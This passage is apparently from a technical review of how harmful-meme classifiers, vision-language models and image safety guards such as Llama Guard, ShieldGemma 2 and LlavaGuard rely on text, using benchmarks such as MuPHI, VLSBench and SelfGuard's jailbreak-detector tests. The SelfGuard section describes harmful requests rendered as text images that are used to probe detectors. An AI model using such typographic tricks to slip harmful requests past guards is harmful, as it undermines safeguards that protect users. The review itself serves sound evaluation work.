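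Their method converts the image and the transcript into CLIP features and passes each through the same small network. If both are available, it adds the two resulting scores. If the transcript is missing, it uses the image score alone. They also tried a variant that merges the features before scoring them. These are the F1 scores for labelling COVID-19 memes as harmful or harmless:

| Test memes with a transcript | VisualBERT | MMBT | MOMENTA | New method, merged features | New method, separate scores |
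|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.6 | 78.0 | 80.8 | 80.8 | 78.7 |
| 70% | 71.2 | 71.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 | 71.7 |
| 50% | 67.5 | 68.0 | 63.5 | 56.3 | 68.1 |
| 10% | 55.0 | 57.0 | 43.0 | 17.3 | 61.0 |

Existing classifiers work badly without a transcript, and the paper attributes their steep falls to strong reliance on text. But the last two columns show that the size of a fall is hard to interpret. Both versions of the new method receive the same image features, yet when 90% of the transcripts are missing, one scores 17.3 and the other 61.0. The images must therefore contain evidence that the lower-scoring version fails to use. That version may handle an empty text input badly.

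The method with separate scores also did better than MOMENTA on a harder task with three levels of harm. When every transcript was missing, its F1 fell from 54.2 to 51.1 on the COVID-19 memes, while MOMENTA's fell from 52.1 to 16.6. On the political memes, the new method's F1 fell from 46.1 to 42.4, and MOMENTA's from 39.0 to 25.9. The researchers suggest that their method uses visual features better and depends less on text.

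The experiment can't establish that the classifier depends less on words, because it removed only the transcript. The paper doesn't describe erasing the words from the images, so CLIP's image encoder could still have supplied much of what the caption said. If the researchers also erased those words and the F1 stayed near 51, their explanation would be much stronger. If the F1 instead fell much further than it did on matched-patch copies, that would suggest the classifier had been using the captions in the images.

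The results are still useful to an operator whose OCR software is unreliable. When the researchers replaced the clean transcripts with PaddleOCR's output, MOMENTA's F1 on the three-level task fell from 52.1 to 40.8, while the new method's fell only from 54.2 to 50.0.

### Figurative meaning in memes without their words

*I Came, I Saw, I Explained* tests text removal on a much larger scale, with eight vision-language models and three meme collections. The models had to recognise figurative meaning, such as irony or metaphor, rather than harm, though the two can overlap. One collection, FigMemes, comes from a 4chan board for political content, and the researchers considered 17 of the 30 memes they examined from it potentially offensive.

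The models were two sizes of Aya-Vision, three of Gemma 3 and three of Qwen2.5-VL. The researchers gave them definitions but no training examples, avoided the word "meme" in the prompt, and averaged the results over five runs. Each model received the original meme, the text-free copy or only the words. The researchers made the copies with PaddleOCR and LaMa, checked them by eye, and edited some low-resolution images by hand.

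The next table gives F1 scores for two of the models. The last column gives the F1 of a model that answers "yes" to everything, calculated from the number of memes of each type. The first six rows are from FigMemes, the sarcasm row is from Memotion 2, and the last row is from MET-Meme.

| Type | Qwen-32B, original | Qwen-32B, text-free | Qwen-32B, words only | Gemma-27B, original | Gemma-27B, text-free | Gemma-27B, words only | Always "yes" |
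|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allusion | 62.48 | 64.78 | 56.69 | 61.32 | 58.66 | 54.66 | 51.7 |
| Exaggeration | 60.06 | 63.66 | 38.21 | 62.32 | 60.87 | 41.53 | 51.7 |
| Irony | 69.81 | 13.56 | 53.36 | 62.51 | 42.68 | 60.68 | 56.4 |
| Anthropomorphism | 56.99 | 53.51 | 17.78 | 52.99 | 53.81 | 13.78 | 34.6 |
| Metaphor | 64.34 | 31.80 | 32.63 | 63.64 | 52.77 | 47.18 | 53.6 |
| Contrast | 68.67 | 68.68 | 65.56 | 62.82 | 61.65 | 66.80 | 40.9 |
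| Sarcasm | 62.58 | 27.00 | 56.85 | 63.38 | 60.46 | 62.77 | 63.4 |
| Metaphor (MET-Meme) | 69.48 | 37.65 | 57.85 | 68.21 | 53.99 | 57.65 | 66.7 |

For irony and sarcasm, all eight models did worse with the text-free copy than with the words alone. The reverse was true for allusion, exaggeration and anthropomorphism (giving human traits to animals or objects). The irony and sarcasm results come from the paper's tables, and its conclusion matches them on irony, but its introduction and one sentence in its results section describe the opposite pattern. The models often did worse on metaphor whichever part was missing. A single average for "reliance on words" would hide these differences, as it would in a harm test that combined nudity with hate speech.

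Qwen-32B's F1 on irony fell from 69.81 to 13.56 when the text was removed. A score that low means the model found irony in only about one in ten of the text-free copies, or fewer, unless its "yes" answers were much less accurate than guesses. But many of those copies may no longer have been ironic. The paper takes its title from a meme that changes Caesar's boast to "I came, I saw, I complained" over a picture of a grumpy cat. Without the words, only the cat is left, and "no" could well be the right answer. The researchers kept the original labels, so the fall includes both errors and answers that the model was right to change. They also had no matched-patch copies to measure how much removing the text damaged the pictures.

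The sarcasm scores show another problem with F1. On the original memes, all eight models scored between 62.6 and 63.5, and labelling every meme sarcastic would score 63.4. The models may barely have distinguished sarcastic memes from others. A lower score on the text-free copies could then result from a model labelling fewer memes sarcastic, rather than from losing an ability to recognise sarcasm.

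### Why accuracy rose when the words disappeared

In a second task, *I Came, I Saw, I Explained* had the models check each FigMemes image for all six types at once. Removing the words raised accuracy but lowered recall for all three models in the main results. The table gives percentages over all the individual yes-or-no decisions.

| Model | Input | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
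| Aya-32B | Original | 57.60 | 24.63 | 83.54 | 38.05 |
| Aya-32B | Text-free | 66.80 | 25.30 | 57.86 | 35.20 |
| Gemma-27B | Original | 55.97 | 24.44 | 87.50 | 38.21 |
| Gemma-27B | Text-free | 62.08 | 23.79 | 65.04 | 34.84 |
| Qwen-72B | Original | 64.69 | 28.24 | 82.12 | 42.03 |
| Qwen-72B | Text-free | 71.91 | 28.76 | 54.31 | 37.60 |

Precision, the share of "yes" answers that are right, hardly changed, so the models had not become better at telling the types apart. They answered "yes" less often, which improves accuracy in this task because most of the correct answers are "no". Memes have an average of 0.93 of the six types, so a model that always answered "no" would be right about 84% of the time.

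The published rates imply that Qwen-72B assigned about 2.7 types per original meme, of which 0.8 were correct and 1.9 wrong. On the text-free copies it assigned about 1.8, of which 0.5 were correct and 1.3 wrong. Removing the words therefore reduced correct types by about 0.3 per meme and wrong ones by about 0.7, which is why accuracy rose by 7 points even though the model missed many more of the types that were present.

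The researchers attribute the extra "yes" answers to a bias towards the meme format. On the 495 memes with no figurative meaning, the models usually named one to three types when they received the original. They were more often right when they received only the picture or only the words. Since these memes had no figurative meaning, richer figurative content can't explain the difference.

The format is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. A complete meme also gives a model more material for a figurative reading, whatever its layout. Adding a neutral caption to the text-free copy, such as "The library opens at nine on weekdays", would help separate these causes. If most of the false alarms returned, the format would be the likely cause. A harm classifier with the same bias would flag fewer images, both harmful and harmless, once the words were removed.

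The models' explanations suggest that they handled words better than pictures. Two raters scored explanations for 90 memes and gave the models their highest marks for covering the text. When an explanation didn't match the meme, the error was usually about the picture. Aya-32B, for example, described a finger lifting a cat's nose as a gesture telling the cat to be quiet. A model can get the right label while misdescribing the picture, which would be consistent with reliance on the words. But the explanation may not reflect how the model chose its label, so this is weaker evidence than a change in the label when the words are removed.

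The wording of the prompt can also change the result of a text-removal test. The researchers repeated the binary tests with a prompt that asked for a score between 0 and 1 instead of "yes" or "no". Average performance changed by less than four points, but some effects of removing the words changed far more. For Aya-8B on irony, removing the words lowered F1 by about 46 points with the yes-or-no prompt (from 56.06 to 10.53) and by about 14 points with the score prompt (from 59.99 to 46.37).

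## Vision-language models and safety guards

General vision-language models and safety guards can often read the words in an image, so they could classify it correctly without using the picture. Nobody appears to have published text-removal results for the best-known image guards, including LlavaGuard, Llama Guard's vision models and ShieldGemma 2. The available evidence comes instead from tests that replace the words or that replace or withhold the picture.

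### The same picture with harmful and harmless words

Saha and colleagues built MuPHI to test harm that arises from combining an image with a caption. They started with 1,400 pairs of an image description and a caption from an earlier dataset, which covers hate speech, physical harm, pornography and fraud. Each description and each caption is harmless alone. They discarded 111 descriptions that an image generator was unlikely to draw well and generated pictures for the rest. They then added the captions with ordinary software, because the generator often misspelled them.

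For the harmless versions, a vision-language model suggested short positive phrases for each scene, annotators picked a suitable one, and software placed it on the same picture. For example, a picture of a person eating with chopsticks has the harmful caption "strange food tastes" and the harmless caption "lunch break". After two annotators had reviewed every image, 659 harmful and 971 harmless memes remained.

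The researchers tested seven models with three prompts: a direct request for a verdict, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and a request to describe the picture and the words separately before judging them together. Every prompt included a transcript of the caption. The table shows macro-F1 for six of the models on 96 MuPHI memes (half of them harmful) and on Hateful Memes. Guessing would score about 50.

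| Model | MuPHI, direct | MuPHI, step by step | MuPHI, separate descriptions | Hateful Memes, direct | Hateful Memes, step by step | Hateful Memes, separate descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.6 | 53.9 | 75.6 | 53.0 | 43.3 | 49.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 57.0 | 62.2 | 63.2 | 45.8 | 51.6 | 56.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 67.3 | 55.9 | 71.1 | 55.2 | 46.1 | 64.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 48.8 | 48.3 | 75.5 | 52.9 | 42.0 | 60.5 |
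| Qwen3-VL-32B | 45.9 | 52.6 | 67.0 | 63.1 | 40.6 | 52.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.1 | 81.2 | 77.7 | 71.7 | 67.1 | 68.3 |

With the direct prompt, the open models did badly on MuPHI mainly because they flagged too many harmless memes. They caught 87.5% to 97.8% of the harmful memes but cleared only 15% to 48% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.5 caught 35 of the 48 harmful memes and cleared 43 of the 48 harmless ones. Most of the models are small, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

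Asking for separate descriptions raised the open models' MuPHI scores by an average of 17.5 points. On Hateful Memes, it helped three of the six open models and hurt the other three. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse on both datasets, and on MuPHI it missed five harmful memes that it had caught with the direct prompt.

The explanations suggest that the models often recognised what was in the picture but did not connect it to the caption. Saha and colleagues had another model compare the open models' explanations with ones that people had corrected. For every model and prompt, at least 87.5% of the explanations covered the picture and the words adequately. Fewer explained why the combination was harmful, with rates as low as 52.1%. One meme shows $100 bills coming out of a machine, with the caption "look like a million bucks". A model described both correctly but missed the suggestion of counterfeiting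 and called the meme benign. As with the explanations of figurative memes, these explanations may not reflect how the models produced their labels.

### What the flip rates show

Saha and colleagues also measured flip rates on the MuPHI pairs, which differ only in their words, and on the Hateful Memes pairs, which differ only in their pictures. The flip rate was below 50% for almost every model and prompt. The correct flip rate was at most 35% on MuPHI and at most 25% on Hateful Memes. Random guessing would give 25%.

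The exact MuPHI rates are hard to reconcile with the scores in the table. A model that correctly labels a share *a* of paired memes must get both memes right in at least 2*a* − 1 of the pairs. With separate descriptions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a macro-F1 of 75.6 on a balanced test set, so its accuracy was at least 75.6%. At that accuracy, its correct flip rate would be at least 51%, well above the reported maximum of 35%. The 457 MuPHI pairs may be harder than the 96 test memes, or the experiments may have differed in some other way. The broad finding that most of the models respond poorly to these changes is safer to rely on than any single percentage.

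Replacing the words, unlike erasing them, can test the effect of the wording separately from that of the meme layout. Both MuPHI memes have a caption, so a classifier that responds only to the layout should give the same answer for each. The picture also needs no inpainting, so a fill can't damage it. If the output changes, the cause is probably the new wording. However, the picture always has words on it, so replacement can't show whether a classifier would recognise a harmful picture without them.

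A classifier that used only the words could get a high correct flip rate on MuPHI. The researchers asked for harmless phrases that were positive or that condemned anything harmful in the scene. A classifier could learn to label encouraging or disapproving phrases as harmless, and would then flip correctly on many pairs without using the picture. A high score on these pairs therefore shows that a classifier responds to the words, but not that it combines them with the picture.

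The results of training on MuPHI fit this concern. Two existing meme classifiers, ProCap and RGCL, and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B all scored about 90 on MuPHI after being trained on it. Across three other meme collections, ProCap averaged 41.8, RGCL 37.7 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 59.6. The models may have learned the style of MuPHI's captions, although real memes also differ from MuPHI in their pictures and subjects. Training a text-only classifier on the captions would show how well the words alone predict the labels.

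The Hateful Memes pairs are a better test of whether a model uses the picture, since a classifier that used only the words would never flip its label between the two memes in a pair. A flip shows that the picture influenced the output, but the model may still have labeled both memes wrongly. Saha and colleagues developed a training method that rewards explanations linking the picture to the words. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it raised the flip rate on these pairs from 18.5% to 30.9%, but the correct flip rate rose only from 16.3% to 20.6%. About two thirds of the increase therefore came from pairs in which the model cleared the hateful meme and flagged the harmless one.

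### When the user's question gives away the answer

Many safety benchmarks for vision-language models pair an image with a user's question. The question is separate from any text in the image, but it can also let a model reach the right verdict without using the image.

In *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) use the term "visual safety information leakage" for cases where a model can recognise the risk in an image and request from the request alone. In one example, a gambling picture comes with a request for a guide to setting up an online gambling site. They tested four benchmarks by giving Llama Guard 3 Vision, Meta's guard for conversations about images, each question with and without its picture. On VLSafe, it flagged 91.35% of the pairs, and for 91.08% it also flagged the question by itself. The gap was less than one percentage point on all four benchmarks.

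This result depends on the guard as well as the benchmarks. A guard that ignored pictures would give the same verdict with and without them, even if the questions revealed nothing. Hu and colleagues' training experiments are better evidence of leakage, because they don't depend on how that guard handles pictures.

The researchers compared ways of training LLaVA-1.5-7B, a general vision-language model, to respond safely. One method used only text, and the others also used pictures. They tested the trained models on JailbreakV, one of the four benchmarks, and on their own VLSBench, for which they rewrote harmful questions so that the risk was apparent only from the picture. The table shows the percentage of safe responses.

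| Safety training | JailbreakV (%) | VLSBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | 6.6 |
| Text-only fine-tuning | 95.8 | 14.0 |
| Fine-tuning with pictures | 81.9 | 21.3 |
| Preference training with pictures | 97.1 | 27.0 |

Text-only training did almost as well as the best method on JailbreakV, but both methods that used images did better than text-only training on VLSBench, which is the pattern leakage would produce. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpers Become Hazards*, applied the VLSBench criterion to 11 earlier benchmarks and judged that seven had leakage.

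In *CSR-Bench*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) used a different text-only control. Their benchmark has 7,405 image-text pairs covering safety, excessive refusal, social bias and false claims about images. For the first three subjects, they had Google's Gemini rewrite each picture and question as one sentence containing the relevant information from both. They then subtracted the score on this sentence from the score on the original pair.

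The paper compares how models handle image-text pairs with how they handle sentences rewritten to carry the same information, and reports the differences for 13 of the 16 models tested. On safety, 12 of the 13 did worse with the picture than with the sentence, and the average difference was −6.8 points. On harmless requests that contain alarming words, all 13 did worse with the picture, by 1.0 to 19.6 points. On bias, three did better with the picture. The models therefore often handled the same information less well when part of it came from a picture, but the rewritten sentence may state the intent more plainly than the original pair, which would make the text version easier.

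Hu and colleagues withheld the picture, which shows whether the user's question is enough on its own. Liu and colleagues put the picture's content into words, which shows whether a model has trouble getting the same information from an image. Liu and colleagues' control could help interpret a text-removal test. If a classifier clears a violent image with its words removed but flags an accurate description of that image, the problem is probably in how it processes the picture rather than how it applies the policy.

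### Which input the verdict follows

In the VLSU benchmark, Palaskar and colleagues asked models to judge each picture alone, each question alone, and both together. Accuracy was about 90% when the picture, the question and the combination were all unsafe, but only 20% to 55% when the picture and the question were each safe and the combination was not. In 34% of the errors on combinations, the model had judged both the picture and the question correctly.

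The researchers concluded that text dominated the combined verdicts. They measured agreement between verdicts with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. When the combined verdict was correct, its agreement with the question-only verdict was 0.576. Its agreement with the picture-only verdict was between 0.37 and 0.39, whether the combined verdict was right or wrong.

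These figures are weak evidence of over-reliance on text. In this dataset, an unsafe question always makes the combination unsafe, but an unsafe picture does not always do so. Even a model that judged every combination correctly would therefore tend to agree more with the question-only verdict than with the picture-only verdict. When the combined verdict was wrong, its agreement with the question-only verdict was 0.154, lower than its agreement with the picture-only verdict. If text dominance caused most of the errors, agreement with the question-only verdict should have been higher.

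A text-removal test on a guard that also receives a user's question needs to control for that question. Suppose a poster contains a slur and the user repeats it in the question. Erasing the slur from the poster leaves it in the question, so the guard may flag both versions, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the guard had relied on visual content. A fixed neutral question, such as "What does this image show?", avoids this problem. If the real questions matter, the tester should also run the guard on the questions alone.

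### Harmful and harmless text in the same style

If only the harmful examples in a test contain writing, a detector can get a high score by flagging any image with lettering.

*SelfGuard* (Jing, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detectors that screen requests to AI assistants rely on the appearance of lettering in images. The first test combined 218 harmful requests rendered as text images with 218 ordinary, harmless image-question pairs. The second used 250 harmful and 250 harmless requests, all rendered as text images in the same style and with the same kinds of variation in font, size, colour and partial covering, so the appearance of the lettering could no longer reveal which requests were harmful. The table gives AUROC.

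| Detector | Harmless examples are ordinary images | Harmless examples are text in the same style |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect-7B | 81.0 | 17.0 |
| HiddenDetect-13B | 96.7 | 59.2 |
| JailDAM | 82.6 | 54.5 |
| SelfGuard | 99.9 | 99.8 |

The scores of the three existing detectors fell sharply, so their success on the first test may have depended partly on the presence of lettering. The wording of the harmless requests in the second test probably contributed to the drop too. They came from XSTest, a collection designed to reveal excessive caution, and can sound dangerous. HiddenDetect-7B's AUROC of 17.0 is far below the 50 expected from guessing, which means that it usually scored harmless requests higher than harmful ones. Losing the lettering as a cue would only lower the AUROC to about 50.

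SelfGuard's score hardly changed, which is good evidence that it did not need the appearance of the lettering, but this does not show that it detected harm. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections and may have differed in phrasing. All the harmless images also came with the instruction "Answer the question in the image." If the harmful ones came with a different instruction, SelfGuard could have separated the two sets by that alone. A stricter control would use the same instruction for both and match the requests for length, form and alarming vocabulary.

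The same control would be useful for memes. A tester could put harmful and harmless captions on the same pictures in the same font and position, and include harmless captions that contain alarming words. MuPHI already keeps the picture the same, but its positive phrases may be too easy to recognise.

### Evidence on dedicated image guards

*SingGuard* compares guards on several benchmarks that combine images with users' questions. In JailBreakV (spelled JailbreakV above), the question often reveals the risk, while VLSBench was designed to prevent this. The table gives F1 scores.

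| Guard | JailBreakV | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.798 | 0.073 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.859 | 0.116 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 0.902 | 0.629 |
| LlavaGuard | 0.319 | 0.687 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 0.945 | 0.631 |
| SingGuard-8B | 0.973 | 0.967 |

The two Llama Guard models did well when the question gave away the risk and very badly when it didn't. VLSBench contains only unsafe pairs, so an F1 of 0.073 means that Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged about 4% of them. Its successor accepts mixed text and image prompts, according to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), but flagged only about 6%. Both results suggest that the models rely heavily on the user's question. They also make Llama Guard 3 Vision a poor choice for measuring leakage, which is what Hu and colleagues used it for. Some of the misses, though, may be pairs that the benchmark labels unsafe but Llama Guard's policy allows.

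LlavaGuard, an open guard designed to judge images against a written policy, shows the reverse pattern. It may use the picture more, but a guard that flagged everything would get a perfect score on VLSBench. Google's tests in *ShieldGemma 2* suggest that LlavaGuard does flag too much. Google relabelled part of the UnsafeBench image collection under its own policies. LlavaGuard flagged about 60% of the images Google labelled harmless when it was given Google's violence policy, and 87% when it was given its original policy. Some of the extra flags may have been correct under the original policy. Because the policy text can change the results this much, a tester must give the guard the same text for the original image and the text-free copy.

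SingGuard's image-only comparison is closer to a text-removal test because it leaves out the user's question. Llama Guard 3 Vision scored 0.0025 on pictures of weapons and 0.19 on pictures of violence. These low scores, together with its high score on JailBreakV, suggest that the guard may need words to recognise harm. Another possible explanation is that its policy permits ordinary photographs of weapons. Comparing its classifications of violent images before and after erasing their captions would help distinguish between the two explanations.

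ShieldGemma 2 would be a convenient guard to test because it takes no user question and its developers intend it to recognise harmful pictures. The way they chose its training images is another reason to check whether it relies on words. They ran a text safety classifier on the captions of web images, kept the images whose captions scored above 0.1 for at least one policy, and drew 120,000 from those. Web captions often repeat words that appear in the image, so this selection may have favoured images containing alarming words. Another model then labelled the images, and it is unknown whether the guard learned to associate such words with harm.

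SingGuard's benchmark could supply some of the pictures that meme datasets lack. Its image subset has 10,697 unsafe images and 29,966 harmless images on sensitive subjects. A tester could use OCR to find the images that contain words and run the text-removal test on them. People would relabel the edited copies, because models did much of the original labelling. The harmless images would show whether a guard was flagging everything.
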